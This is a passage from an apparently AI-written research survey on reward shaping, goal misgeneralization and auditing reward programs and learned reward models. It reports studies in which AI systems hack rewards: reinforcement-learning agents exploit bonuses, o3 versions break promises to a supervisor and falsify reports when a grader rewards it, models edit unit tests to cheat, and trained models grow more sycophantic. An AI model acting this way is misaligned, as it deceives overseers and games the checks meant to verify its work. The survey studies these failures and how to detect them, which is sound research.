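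One exception is the task of standing a peg upright, where policies trained on both kinds of reward always succeeded, but the human-written reward got an alignment score of 0.96 and Eureka's only 0.46. The comparison is also uneven, as in Eureka's original tests, because each search could choose among many programs (here 20 or 40).

Low scores for human-written rewards don't always reflect misbehavior, either. On the package task, the humanoid trained on the human-written reward reached the package but never delivered it. It may have exploited the reward, or it may have needed more than the ten million training steps it got, and the paper's scores don't show which. Neither group measured how often human-written and generated reward programs lead to unwanted behavior among policies that succeed equally often. Without that comparison, we can't say whether humans or language models write safer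 rewards.

The evidence fits better with a problem in reward shaping itself, whether a person or a language model writes the reward. Language models change how many reward programs are written and how closely people read them. A person who spends several days writing one reward will probably watch the robot many times, but an automatic search can discard 39 programs and return the fortieth without anyone having seen the robot move.

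### What the success rate hides

The success rate for the package task didn't show how the humanoid did it. In general, tests that check only the final state can't detect that an object was dropped, dragged or thrown if it ends up in the right place.

Sometimes the designer wants a solution nobody prescribed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that sparse rewards allow such solutions, and gives the example of move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Throwing the package is also an unprescribed solution, and it counts as misbehavior only because the instruction was to push with steady contact. If the designer had just wanted the package moved, and it contained nothing fragile, throwing it might have been the better method.

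A success test can't distinguish a clever policy from a misbehaving one unless it covers everything the designer cares about, and people often notice what they care about only after seeing the robot violate it. In RDA's search, the humanoid that shoved the package with its torso had a perfect success rate within the first two rounds, so a search that stopped once the task was solved would have returned that policy.

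## Whether a policy learns to pursue the terms themselves

Rewriting a bonus as a potential changes which behavior earns the most reward from the reward program when the door is open. But the trained policy runs without the program, so what it does in that situation depends on what it learned in training.

### What the policy receives

At each step of training, the reward program gives the learner a single number. When a DoorKey agent takes the key, the three-term program returns 0.20, with no label to show that this is a bonus for the key. Eureka records each term's value and sends these records to GPT-4, but the policy learns only from the total.

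PPO trains an actor, which is the policy itself, together with a critic, which predicts the return that will follow from what the agent currently sees. An action becomes more likely if it leads to more return than the critic predicted. Both the actor and the critic can rely on any feature of the observation that correlates with reward in the training levels, whether or not the reward program measures it.

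Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic of an agent trained on CoinRun, the coin-collecting game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers gave the trained critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. It predicted much more return at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. An actor that had learned to seek what the critic valued would have stayed at the wall, so the two had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

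The reward program records which milestone bonuses it has already given, but the policy may be unable to observe that record. If every training level contains only one key, "take any key in view" and "take the first key" receive exactly the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them.

### Which terms might come first

A simple calculation suggests that a frequent bonus will shape the policy before the task reward does. Suppose that a share p of the agent's attempts have some trait, such as taking the key. The covariance between the trait and the reward is then

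p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to connect covariances like this one to how quickly a trait spreads during training.

Suppose an untrained DoorKey agent takes the key in 10% of attempts, and 1% of those attempts reach the goal and earn 0.5. Under the sparse reward, the covariance is 0.09 × 0.005 = 0.00045. A bonus of 0.2 for taking the key raises it to 0.09 × 0.205 = 0.018, about 41 times as much. (PPO rescales its learning signal, so the ratio is only a rough guide.) The agent should therefore come to take the key more often well before it has learned much about the goal. Once it takes the key in every attempt, p(1 − p) is zero, and this kind of selection no longer makes taking the key more or less frequent.

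In the paper's toy experiment, the researchers kept the reward function fixed and changed only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the quality that the reward measured. The Price equation closely tracked the trait's rise. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated with high reward.

This argument is still about speed and doesn't establish what an agent will pursue after a shift. The nearest experimental evidence is in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), which used DoorKey but no language model. A numerical search set the size of the rewards for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. The selected function rewards the first pickup, drop and toggle of each episode, so these terms work much like milestone bonuses. On the 8×8 grid, agents trained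 with this function averaged 83% success over the whole of training.

Metoyer then trained new agents on the same reward with one extra action, which collected all the bonus reward available at that moment. Average success fell to 14%, below that of agents with no bonuses. Yet the bonuses could add at most 0.64 to an episode's return, with or without the extra action, so an agent would have earned more by using the action and then reaching the goal than by stopping after the action. In an earlier study by Metoyer, agents with a similar hand-designed reward learned to press a button that collected the bonuses and gave up solving the task, although solving it was optimal under the reward. The agents apparently learned to collect the easy reward first, which kept them from learning the rest.

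These agents could take the shortcut throughout training. The results show that learning can stall on a bonus, but not what a trained policy would pursue in new conditions.

### A test for the needless key

When an agent fetches a needless key after a shift, running the reward program on its trajectory helps to show why, as described earlier. The test is clearer with a second trajectory for comparison, the one the designer wanted in the same level:

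```text
observed = what the trained agent did in the new level
intended = what the designer wanted it to do there

if score(observed) > score(intended):
    the reward is misspecified
else if the agent acted competently:
    the goal misgeneralized
else:
    the agent lacks the skill
```

The score should be the full discounted return, with the discount factor used in training. Comparing two trajectories also avoids having to define "low reward", which Langosco and colleagues left open. Since one run may be a fluke, it's better to compare averages over many levels.

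For an example, take a gridworld where the agent can carry several keys. The level has five keys and a locked door that needs only one. The shortest route takes a key on step 5, opens the door on step 15 and reaches the goal on step 30. Collecting all five keys, one every five steps, delays the door and the goal by 20 steps. With rewards of 1 for the goal, 0.2 for a key and 0.25 for the door, and a discount factor of 0.99, the scores are:

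| Reward program | One key, then the goal | Five keys, then the goal | Diagnosis if a capable agent takes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.740 | 0.605 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Bonuses for the first key and the door | 1.145 | 0.971 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Bonuses for every key and the door | 1.145 | 1.643 | Reward misspecification |

The agent takes the same path in all three rows. If every training level had one key, the bonus for every key and the bonus for the first key would also have given the agent the same rewards throughout training. The diagnosis can therefore depend on a line of code that made no difference to what the agent learned.

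The check for competence is harder to automate. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how probable a trajectory is for an agent heading for some goal and for an arbitrary policy with no goal. They computed this in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Simpler signs are available for the key, such as whether the agent takes short paths to the keys and whether it can still reach the goal afterwards.

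Finding that a reward program is misspecified does not establish what the policy has learned. If the door is open and the key bonus is large enough, an agent that maximizes the program's reward and an agent that has just learned to fetch keys would both detour to the key. Telling them apart requires levels where the program stops rewarding key collection, such as levels with extra keys where only the first earns a bonus.

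### Proxies that arise without shaping

Agents can learn proxies from rewards that contain no shaping terms, as the CoinRun agents did. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent passed through an invisible, randomly placed coin, to see how often agents would touch a coin by accident on their way to the end of the level. The agents reached visible coins somewhat more often, so they were not ignoring the coin entirely. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere.

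Agents in mazes behaved similarly. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a small region of the corner helped only partly, and the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished color from shape, so the preference for color must have come from the network or the training algorithm.

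The experiment closest to the needless key is Keys and Chests. The agent roams a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

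This is goal misgeneralization by the scoring test, since the reward gives nothing for extra keys and favors opening the chests sooner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to collect keys partly because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) writes the suspected goal as a second reward function, which rewards keys as well as chests. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two functions favor nearly the same behavior, except that the second favors collecting keys a little too early. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the second function favors long detours for keys. The paper calls levels of this latter kind "distinguishing" because the two goals favor clearly different behavior in them.

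A language model asked to speed up learning in this maze might plausibly write that second reward function. That function would directly reward agents for the goal that Langosco and colleagues' agents learned without being directly rewarded for it.

### Whether shaping adds to the problem

There is reason to expect a bonus for keys to make hoarding worse. Without the bonus, a key is worth something only if there is a chest left to open. An agent that values keys even when no chests are left is using a shortcut, and training on more varied levels would correct it. With a bonus for every key, keys are worth something even without chests, so the critic's prediction that they are valuable is partly right, and training on more varied levels won't fully correct the hoarding.

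Each added reward term also gives the learner another quantity for which it can form a proxy. A reward program with terms for approaching a handle, gripping it and keeping the torso upright gives the learner three quantities to predict besides success. It may predict each one from features that just happen to accompany it in training. For example, a robot could learn to reach for shiny objects if every handle in the simulator was shiny.

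On the other hand, a sparse reward leaves much about the learned goal undecided, as the choice between the red line and the yellow gem shows. An additional term could settle some of this. If the coins in CoinRun lie at different points in the last fifth of the level, a term for getting closer to the coin would penalize the agent for jumping past the coin and moving away from it. Under the sparse reward, the agent would only miss out on the ten points.

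Nait El Barj and Sautory provide some evidence that a different reward can help even if the training levels stay the same. They trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. For the last third of training, they replaced the original reward with a reward model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of runs in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. The mouse then generalized better for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could be and about equally well for three others. The new reward did not help when the region was so small that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

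Rewarding the steps of a task can fail badly as a way to teach an agent to do the task as a person would, because the agent may stop at one of the steps. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example.

A reward term can distinguish between candidate goals only if those goals earn different rewards in at least some training levels. A bonus for a necessary step, such as taking the key to a locked door, doesn't distinguish between them because every successful run includes that step. Such bonuses seem more likely to strengthen a proxy than to weaken it. A term that tracks the intended object, such as the distance to a coin that moves around, is more likely to help. But bonuses for taking keys may make little difference if agents learn to value keys without them, as they did in Keys and Chests.

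### Seeking the reward itself

An agent might also learn to pursue reward itself, regardless of what the program rewards. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued against assuming this. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever led to it, and the resulting policy may have no representation of reward. It may fetch keys because training reinforced fetching keys, just as people can keep up a habit without thinking about its benefits.

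Proofs that certain algorithms end up with a reward-maximizing policy assume that the learner keeps trying every option. Someone who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. Metoyer's earlier agents also fit Turner's view, since they stopped solving a task even though solving it would have earned the most reward.

The main reply is that training still selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. A system that understands its situation well enough could earn that reward by working out what will be rewarded and doing it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

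The summary accompanying *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* includes an example in which a user asks a language model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

Such examples are suggestive, but a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. To measure this, Højmark and colleagues change the beliefs and observe whether the behavior changes. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

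gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the developer wants f)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences matters because a model told only the grader's preference may treat it as its users' preference too.

The group applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The gap also grew in a second test, which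 involved falsifying reports.

The same trend appeared for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, whether the other party was the developer, the users or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

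The group also tried the method on models that researchers at Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. For one style feature, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (LessWrong user vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The replication used a different model and training run, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

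Whether a policy learns to pursue the reward terms themselves may depend partly on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a policy can either learn separate behaviors that earn high reward or reason about reward directly. More diverse training environments make the policy more likely to end up reasoning about reward, because working out what will be rewarded helps in every environment, while a behavior such as fetching keys helps in only one. With enough diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant in the toy model even if it is very rare at the start.

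*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for separating the training pressures that cause a trait to increase into measurable parts. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

These results probably don't apply to small agents trained on generated reward code. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known agent that drove a boat in circles instead of finishing a race. It was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward model and so could not have been seeking reward in this sense. The same is true of a DoorKey agent, whose observations contain no information about what the program rewards. Eureka's policies each train on a single task with a single reward program,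 so a general strategy of finding out what earns reward would be of little use to them.

A robot controlled by a language model might instead learn to pursue whatever it believes the reward code rewards, especially if it trained on many tasks with many reward programs. For example, it might fetch a needless key only if it believed that the code rewarded keys. Running the reward program on its trajectory would not reveal this, because the behavior would depend on the robot's belief about the program.

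### An experiment on shaping terms

None of the studies described so far trains agents on generated reward code and then tests how strongly each term influences the finished policy after a shift. Metoyer's comes closest in its choice of task, but it retrained the agents when the conditions changed. A direct test could start with one gridworld and four rewards:

- **Sparse:** a reward for reaching the goal and nothing else.
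- **Milestone:** the same reward plus 0.2 for the first key and 0.25 for opening the door.
- **Potential:** the same two amounts as a potential, set to zero at the end of the episode.
- **Faded:** the milestone bonuses at first, shrinking to zero halfway through training.

All agents would train in levels with one key and a locked door. The researchers would then freeze the policies and run them in levels with five keys, where the agent can carry them all but needs only one. They would mainly measure how many surplus keys each agent collects. None of the four reward functions rewards a second key, so a capable agent that makes detours for more has misgeneralized, whichever one it trained on. The researchers would also run levels where the agent can't see the surplus keys, to measure how many it picks up by accident. The CoinRun experiments used an invisible coin for the same purpose.

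The experiment would need to control for differences in skill. With equal training, agents with the sparse reward would probably solve far fewer levels than the others, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and it's hard to tell which goal an agent has learned if it rarely reaches the goal. One solution is to train every agent until it solves, say, 95% of levels. But agents with the sparse reward would then train for much longer, so some of the milestone agents should train for just as long to check whether the extra training matters.

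If milestone agents collect more surplus keys than sparse agents, the bonus has strengthened the proxy; if they collect fewer, it has helped them learn the intended goal. If the proxy is stronger, the potential helps show whether early reward alone could have caused it. Agents trained on the potential also get a reward as soon as they take the key, but they lose that reward by the end. If they collect as many surplus keys as milestone agents, the early reward alone is probably enough to create the habit. The faded bonus tests whether the habit continues after the bonus is gone.

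With 20 agents per reward, this would take 80 training runs, compared with the 1,900 in Metoyer's study. The next stage would take reward programs written by a language model, remove one term at a time, and test each trained policy on levels where that term and the task call for different behavior. It would need many programs because results vary so much between them.

Agents learn to value keys even without a bonus, which could hide the effect of the shaping term. Another version of the experiment could therefore give a bonus for picking up a ball that the task never requires. Agents trained with the sparse reward would have no reason to touch the ball. For agents trained with the faded bonus, picking it up would waste time throughout the second half of training, so if they still went out of their way for the ball at the end, they would be pursuing something they had learned to value only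 from the shaping term.

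## Auditing reward code compared with auditing learned reward models

Testing what a policy has learned takes many training runs. An auditor can check the reward itself, whether a program or a learned reward model, with much less work and often before any policy is trained.

### Auditing a short program

This DoorKey program has a fault in one of its bonuses:

```python
def reward(goal_reward, state, memory):
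    terms = {"goal": goal_reward, "key": 0.0, "door": 0.0}
    if state["has_key"] and not memory["key"]:
        terms["key"] = 0.20       # bonus for taking the key
        memory["key"] = True
    if state["door_open"]:
        terms["door"] = 0.05      # bonus for opening the door
    return sum(terms.values()), terms
```

An auditor can find this error just by reading the code. The comment describes a bonus for opening the door, but the condition only checks whether the door is open, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05 on every step while the door is open.

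To see whether this matters, the auditor can run the program on a few handwritten trajectories. In both runs in the table, the agent takes the key on step 5 and opens the door on step 15. It then reaches the goal on step 25 in one run and stands still until the 640-step limit in the other. As in the earlier examples, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a reward on step t is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ.

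| Term | Reaches the goal | Stands still after opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.78 | 0 |
| Key bonus | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Door bonus | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| Total | 1.42 | 4.48 |

Standing still scores about three times as much as finishing, so the reward is misspecified. If the agent could collect the door bonus only once, the totals would be 1.01 and 0.23. Knox knows of no more powerful way to find a misaligned reward than to take two runs, one of which people would clearly prefer, and check whether that run gets the higher reward.

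The program returns its terms separately, so the auditor can also log them during training. If an agent learned to exploit this fault, its door bonus would rise to about 31 per episode before discounting, while its goal reward stayed at zero.

The same scores can show that a term isn't potential-based. A potential-based term gives every finished run from the same starting state the same discounted total, and the door bonus doesn't. The key bonus does give both runs the same total, but only because both take the key. A run that never took it would get 0 from this term instead of 0.19. Because a few matching totals don't prove that a term is potential-based, the auditor should also check the formula.

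Finally, the auditor can delete a term and train a new agent. This takes a lot of compute, but it measures the term's effect on learning, which the other checks can't. It works best with one change at a time. In the first DoorKey revision described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed one bonus and added another, so an auditor can't tell from the higher success rate how much harm the old bonus had done.

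### What reading misses

Reward code doesn't show what it leaves out, so an auditor needs a list of what matters from another source to notice an omission. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that encourages a car to make progress but ignores its passengers. The car may then brake and accelerate violently, because the reward doesn't penalize this. The paper's own list for driving includes obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car and effects on people outside it.

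Terms that look sensible individually can also combine to reward bad behavior. One published driving reward in Knox's slides gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash. In the DoorKey program, the line of code for the door bonus would look equally wrong whether the bonus were 0.005 or 0.02 per step, but finishing would still earn more than standing still at 0.005 and would not at 0.02.

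Whether a reward works also depends on the environment. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

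One expert's reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under this reward was the right one. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy under the same reward values was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

An auditor could search for layouts like this, but the ones that expose a flaw may not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes such a search for driving, in which a car trained to follow its reward crashed on a road with only two other cars.

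How well a reward function works also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did over all of training, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. With one function, agents averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger when trained with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 when trained with A2C. Reading the function would not reveal this difference, because it comes from how the algorithms learn.

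Finally, readable code can call something unreadable. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, split a robot's task into stages and reward each state with

R = k + ⅓ × tanh(D(state))

Here k is the number of the current stage, and D is a neural network that has learned to recognize states from runs that got past that stage. A state in a later stage always earns more than one in an earlier stage, because tanh keeps the learned part between −⅓ and ⅓. Within a stage, though, the reward depends entirely on D, so the auditor still has to examine a learned model.

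### How well people judge reward functions

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour and could train agents to test their ideas. Even so, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

Most of them (83%) scored each state by how good it was to be in, as if the agent would experience it only once. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Knowing this didn't always help. The person who submitted a reward of 0.5 for being only hungry had warned that a positive reward for that state could keep the agent at the water.

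These people were designing rewards rather than auditing them, so the evidence about auditing is indirect. But they understood the task and had only four numbers to consider, far fewer than in a typical generated program.

Published driving rewards suggest that more time and peer review don't reliably solve the problem. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and judged that 13 used reward shaping. For nine reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

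The remaining two failed a test of risk. To see how this test works, suppose a completed drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The reward ranks these outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore prefers it to a parked car, and would do so for any crash rate below one in six. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager. (One was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

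Only one of the ten papers examined most closely fully specified the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Without these details, an auditor can't calculate a run's discounted return.

The closest thing to a test of auditors comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of runs. If there are no ties, it is

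(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

In the driving example, most people would rank a completed drive first, then staying parked, then a 10% risk of crashing, then a certain crash. The reward reverses only the middle two. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the same order as in people's ranking, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

The group asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They could see both functions, videos of 12 runs and an expert ranking of those runs. With this information alone, they chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing each function's coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95%. Without the coefficient, three people made no mistakes, but more than half did no better than chance.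 One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The researchers tested the coefficient under unusually favorable conditions. They took the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure of success, which they also used to decide which reward function was better. A real person's ranking would probably be less reliable.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used one researcher's judgments of videos instead. They asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups had only six and five people, so the size of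 the effect is very uncertain.

The coefficient needs only the total reward for each run, so it works just as well for a learned reward model. Ma and colleagues used it for the program filter in their racing system.

### Looking inside learned reward models

Early work on learned reward models tried to recover the rule a model had learned. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to reproduce the reward in a gridworld. The correct reward was 1 when the agent moved onto the goal square and 0 otherwise. The network's input was one image from before each move and one from after.

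The researchers first used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The image from before the move had little effect, although the correct rule needs it to locate the goal. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so they guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with images made by hand. Removing the goal raised the output to almost 1, and adding a second goal lowered it to almost 0 even when the agent had reached the first.

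This wrong rule did surprisingly little harm. In levels with two goals, agents trained on the faulty network did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's outputs were wrong but still slightly higher when the agent reached a goal. But the network would fail badly if the agent could make the goals disappear, because it would reward the agent for doing so.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) tries to simplify rewards before people inspect them. The method searches for a potential-based shaping term that makes the reward as sparse or as smooth as possible when added to it. In gridworlds with potential-based shaping, this recovered something close to the original reward. Reward models trained on preferences remained noisy, probably because they contained real errors that no potential could cancel. Since the method only needs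 to run the reward function, an auditor could also use it on generated code to separate harmless shaping from terms that might change the best policy.

Another option is to learn the reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree. But *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can make the reward work less well.

Most of the recent methods for auditing learned reward models are for models that score text written by language models. These reward models often respond to style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results in which many do little better than chance on hard comparisons that control for style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to describe such faults in words. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that a reward model seemed to favor wrongly, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data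 based on such features improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector instead. One language model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability, A, that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also gets reward for fooling the Auditor, which keeps training on the Hacker's new exploits.

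The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new language model on the reward

R × Aᵞ

where R is the original score and γ sets how strict the Auditor is. With γ = 1, an answer that scores 5 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine gets 0.5.

Ordinary training on the reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the Auditor raised it to 36.4%. Ordinary training raised the rate of cheating on coding tasks from 3.8% to 56.9%, while training with the Auditor raised it to 18.4%. The models trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more coding tasks.

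If R is negative, a low A in the formula raises the reward towards zero, so a suspicious answer with a bad score would lose less than an honest one with the same score. The usual way of training reward models determines only the differences between scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores themselves are positive.

More importantly for an audit, the Auditor flags individual answers but doesn't identify what is wrong with the reward model, so a person would still have to look through the flagged answers for a pattern.

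### A reward stored as a table

Some generated rewards are tables of fixed scores rather than code or a neural network. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) examined a table of 9,954 scores that a language model had given to moves in Connect Four. Training used these scores as a shaping term, in addition to a reward for winning.

Anyone can read the individual scores, but there is no written rule behind them to inspect. An auditor can still use the rules of the game to check which moves block a win, create a threat or allow the opponent to win. The scores had the right sign, or were close enough to zero for neutral moves, in 79.8% of cases. Of 3,444 avoidable mistakes, 556 had a positive score. Luan and colleagues had to correct their checking program because it had mislabeled some defensive moves.

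Even correct scores would have had limited effect, because the table didn't cover most of the positions that came up in training. It had scores for 34% of a conventional agent's moves and 43% of the moves made by an agent controlled by a language model. The shaping reward for all other moves was zero. A reward program, by contrast, can calculate a reward for any position.

Another fault could occur with any kind of reward. According to the description of the language-model agent's training, moves from worse-than-average games had negative weight, so the agent should have become less likely to make them. But all 1,400 weights in the training logs were positive, so training seems to have reinforced those moves too, only more weakly. An auditor who looked only at the reward would have missed this.

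In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues trained agents with a simple rule-based shaping reward. These agents won 46.7% of their games, compared with 57.2% for agents rewarded only for the result. Reversing the sign of the shaping reward lowered the win rate to 2.8%. The agents were clearly responding to the shaping reward, but the original version didn't help them win. Each condition had only three training runs, so the harm from the original version is much less certain than the harm from the reversed one.

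### Code and learned models on the same questions

| Question | Reward program | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a term wrong? | Read the line and run it separately | Guess what the network responds to, then change that in the input |
| Is a term missing? | Compare the code with an outside list | Test whether the score responds to each item on such a list |
| How will an agent behave? | Score chosen runs, then train agents | Score chosen runs, then train agents |
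| How can one repair a fault? | Edit the code | Retrain the network or correct its output |

The clearest advantage of code is that a wrong term is easier to find. The DoorKey fault takes one careful reading to find, while Michaud and colleagues needed saliency maps, a lucky guess and handmade images to find a similarly simple fault in a network. The advantage shrinks as programs grow. The human-written reward that Mu and colleagues describe for opening a cabinet door has more than 100 lines and 10 candidate terms. An automatic search may also produce hundreds of programs, although an auditor only needs to read the one that trains the final policy.

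A learned reward model may do better than reward code when the code would be missing a term. People who compare videos can object to a thrown package even if nobody thought to write a rule against throwing. If enough comparisons include such behavior, the model can learn to penalize it. But it's harder to confirm that the model has learned this than to check whether a program has a term for it.

Reward code offers little advantage over a learned reward model for predicting behavior. Auditors can score chosen runs and compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the same way for both. In Muslimani and colleagues' first study, practitioners could read the whole reward function but still predicted behavior poorly without the coefficient.

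Repair is easier with code, since deleting a bonus removes it completely. In a learned model, a correction can push training towards a different fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how subtracting a penalty for long answers from a reward model's score leads training to exploit other features that correlate with quality. Something similar can happen with code. After someone fixes the door bonus in the DoorKey program, the key bonus can still make a needless detour worthwhile when the door is already open. But the auditor can see the remaining bonus and calculate when it matters.

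None of the studies discussed here directly compares people auditing a reward program with people auditing a learned reward model for the same task. The evidence on code comes mostly from gridworlds and driving, and the recent evidence on learned models comes from text, so the success rates aren't comparable. For a fair test, researchers could train a network to reproduce a faulty program's rewards, then give the program to half the auditors and the network to the other half, so that both groups look for the same fault.

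Auditing either kind of reward does not show what goal the policy pursues, so an auditor has to examine the policy itself. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, while agents trained on Michaud and colleagues' faulty reward network still went to the goals. Luan and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors looked for a deliberately hidden objective in a language model by studying its behavior, internal workings and training data.

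## Methods for keeping shaping terms from becoming goals

An auditor can edit a faulty term, and rewriting a bonus as a potential keeps it from changing which behavior scores highest, but neither step guarantees that the policy learns the intended goal. Designers can also adjust the reward as training proceeds, change the training conditions, choose different terms or use another source of feedback. Some of these changes address misspecification and others address goal misgeneralization, though few experiments measure the two separately.

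### Fading the shaping terms

The simplest method is to use shaping terms early in training and then remove them. If they should be gone by step T, a linear schedule gives this reward at step t:

R = task reward + max(0, 1 − t/T) × shaping terms

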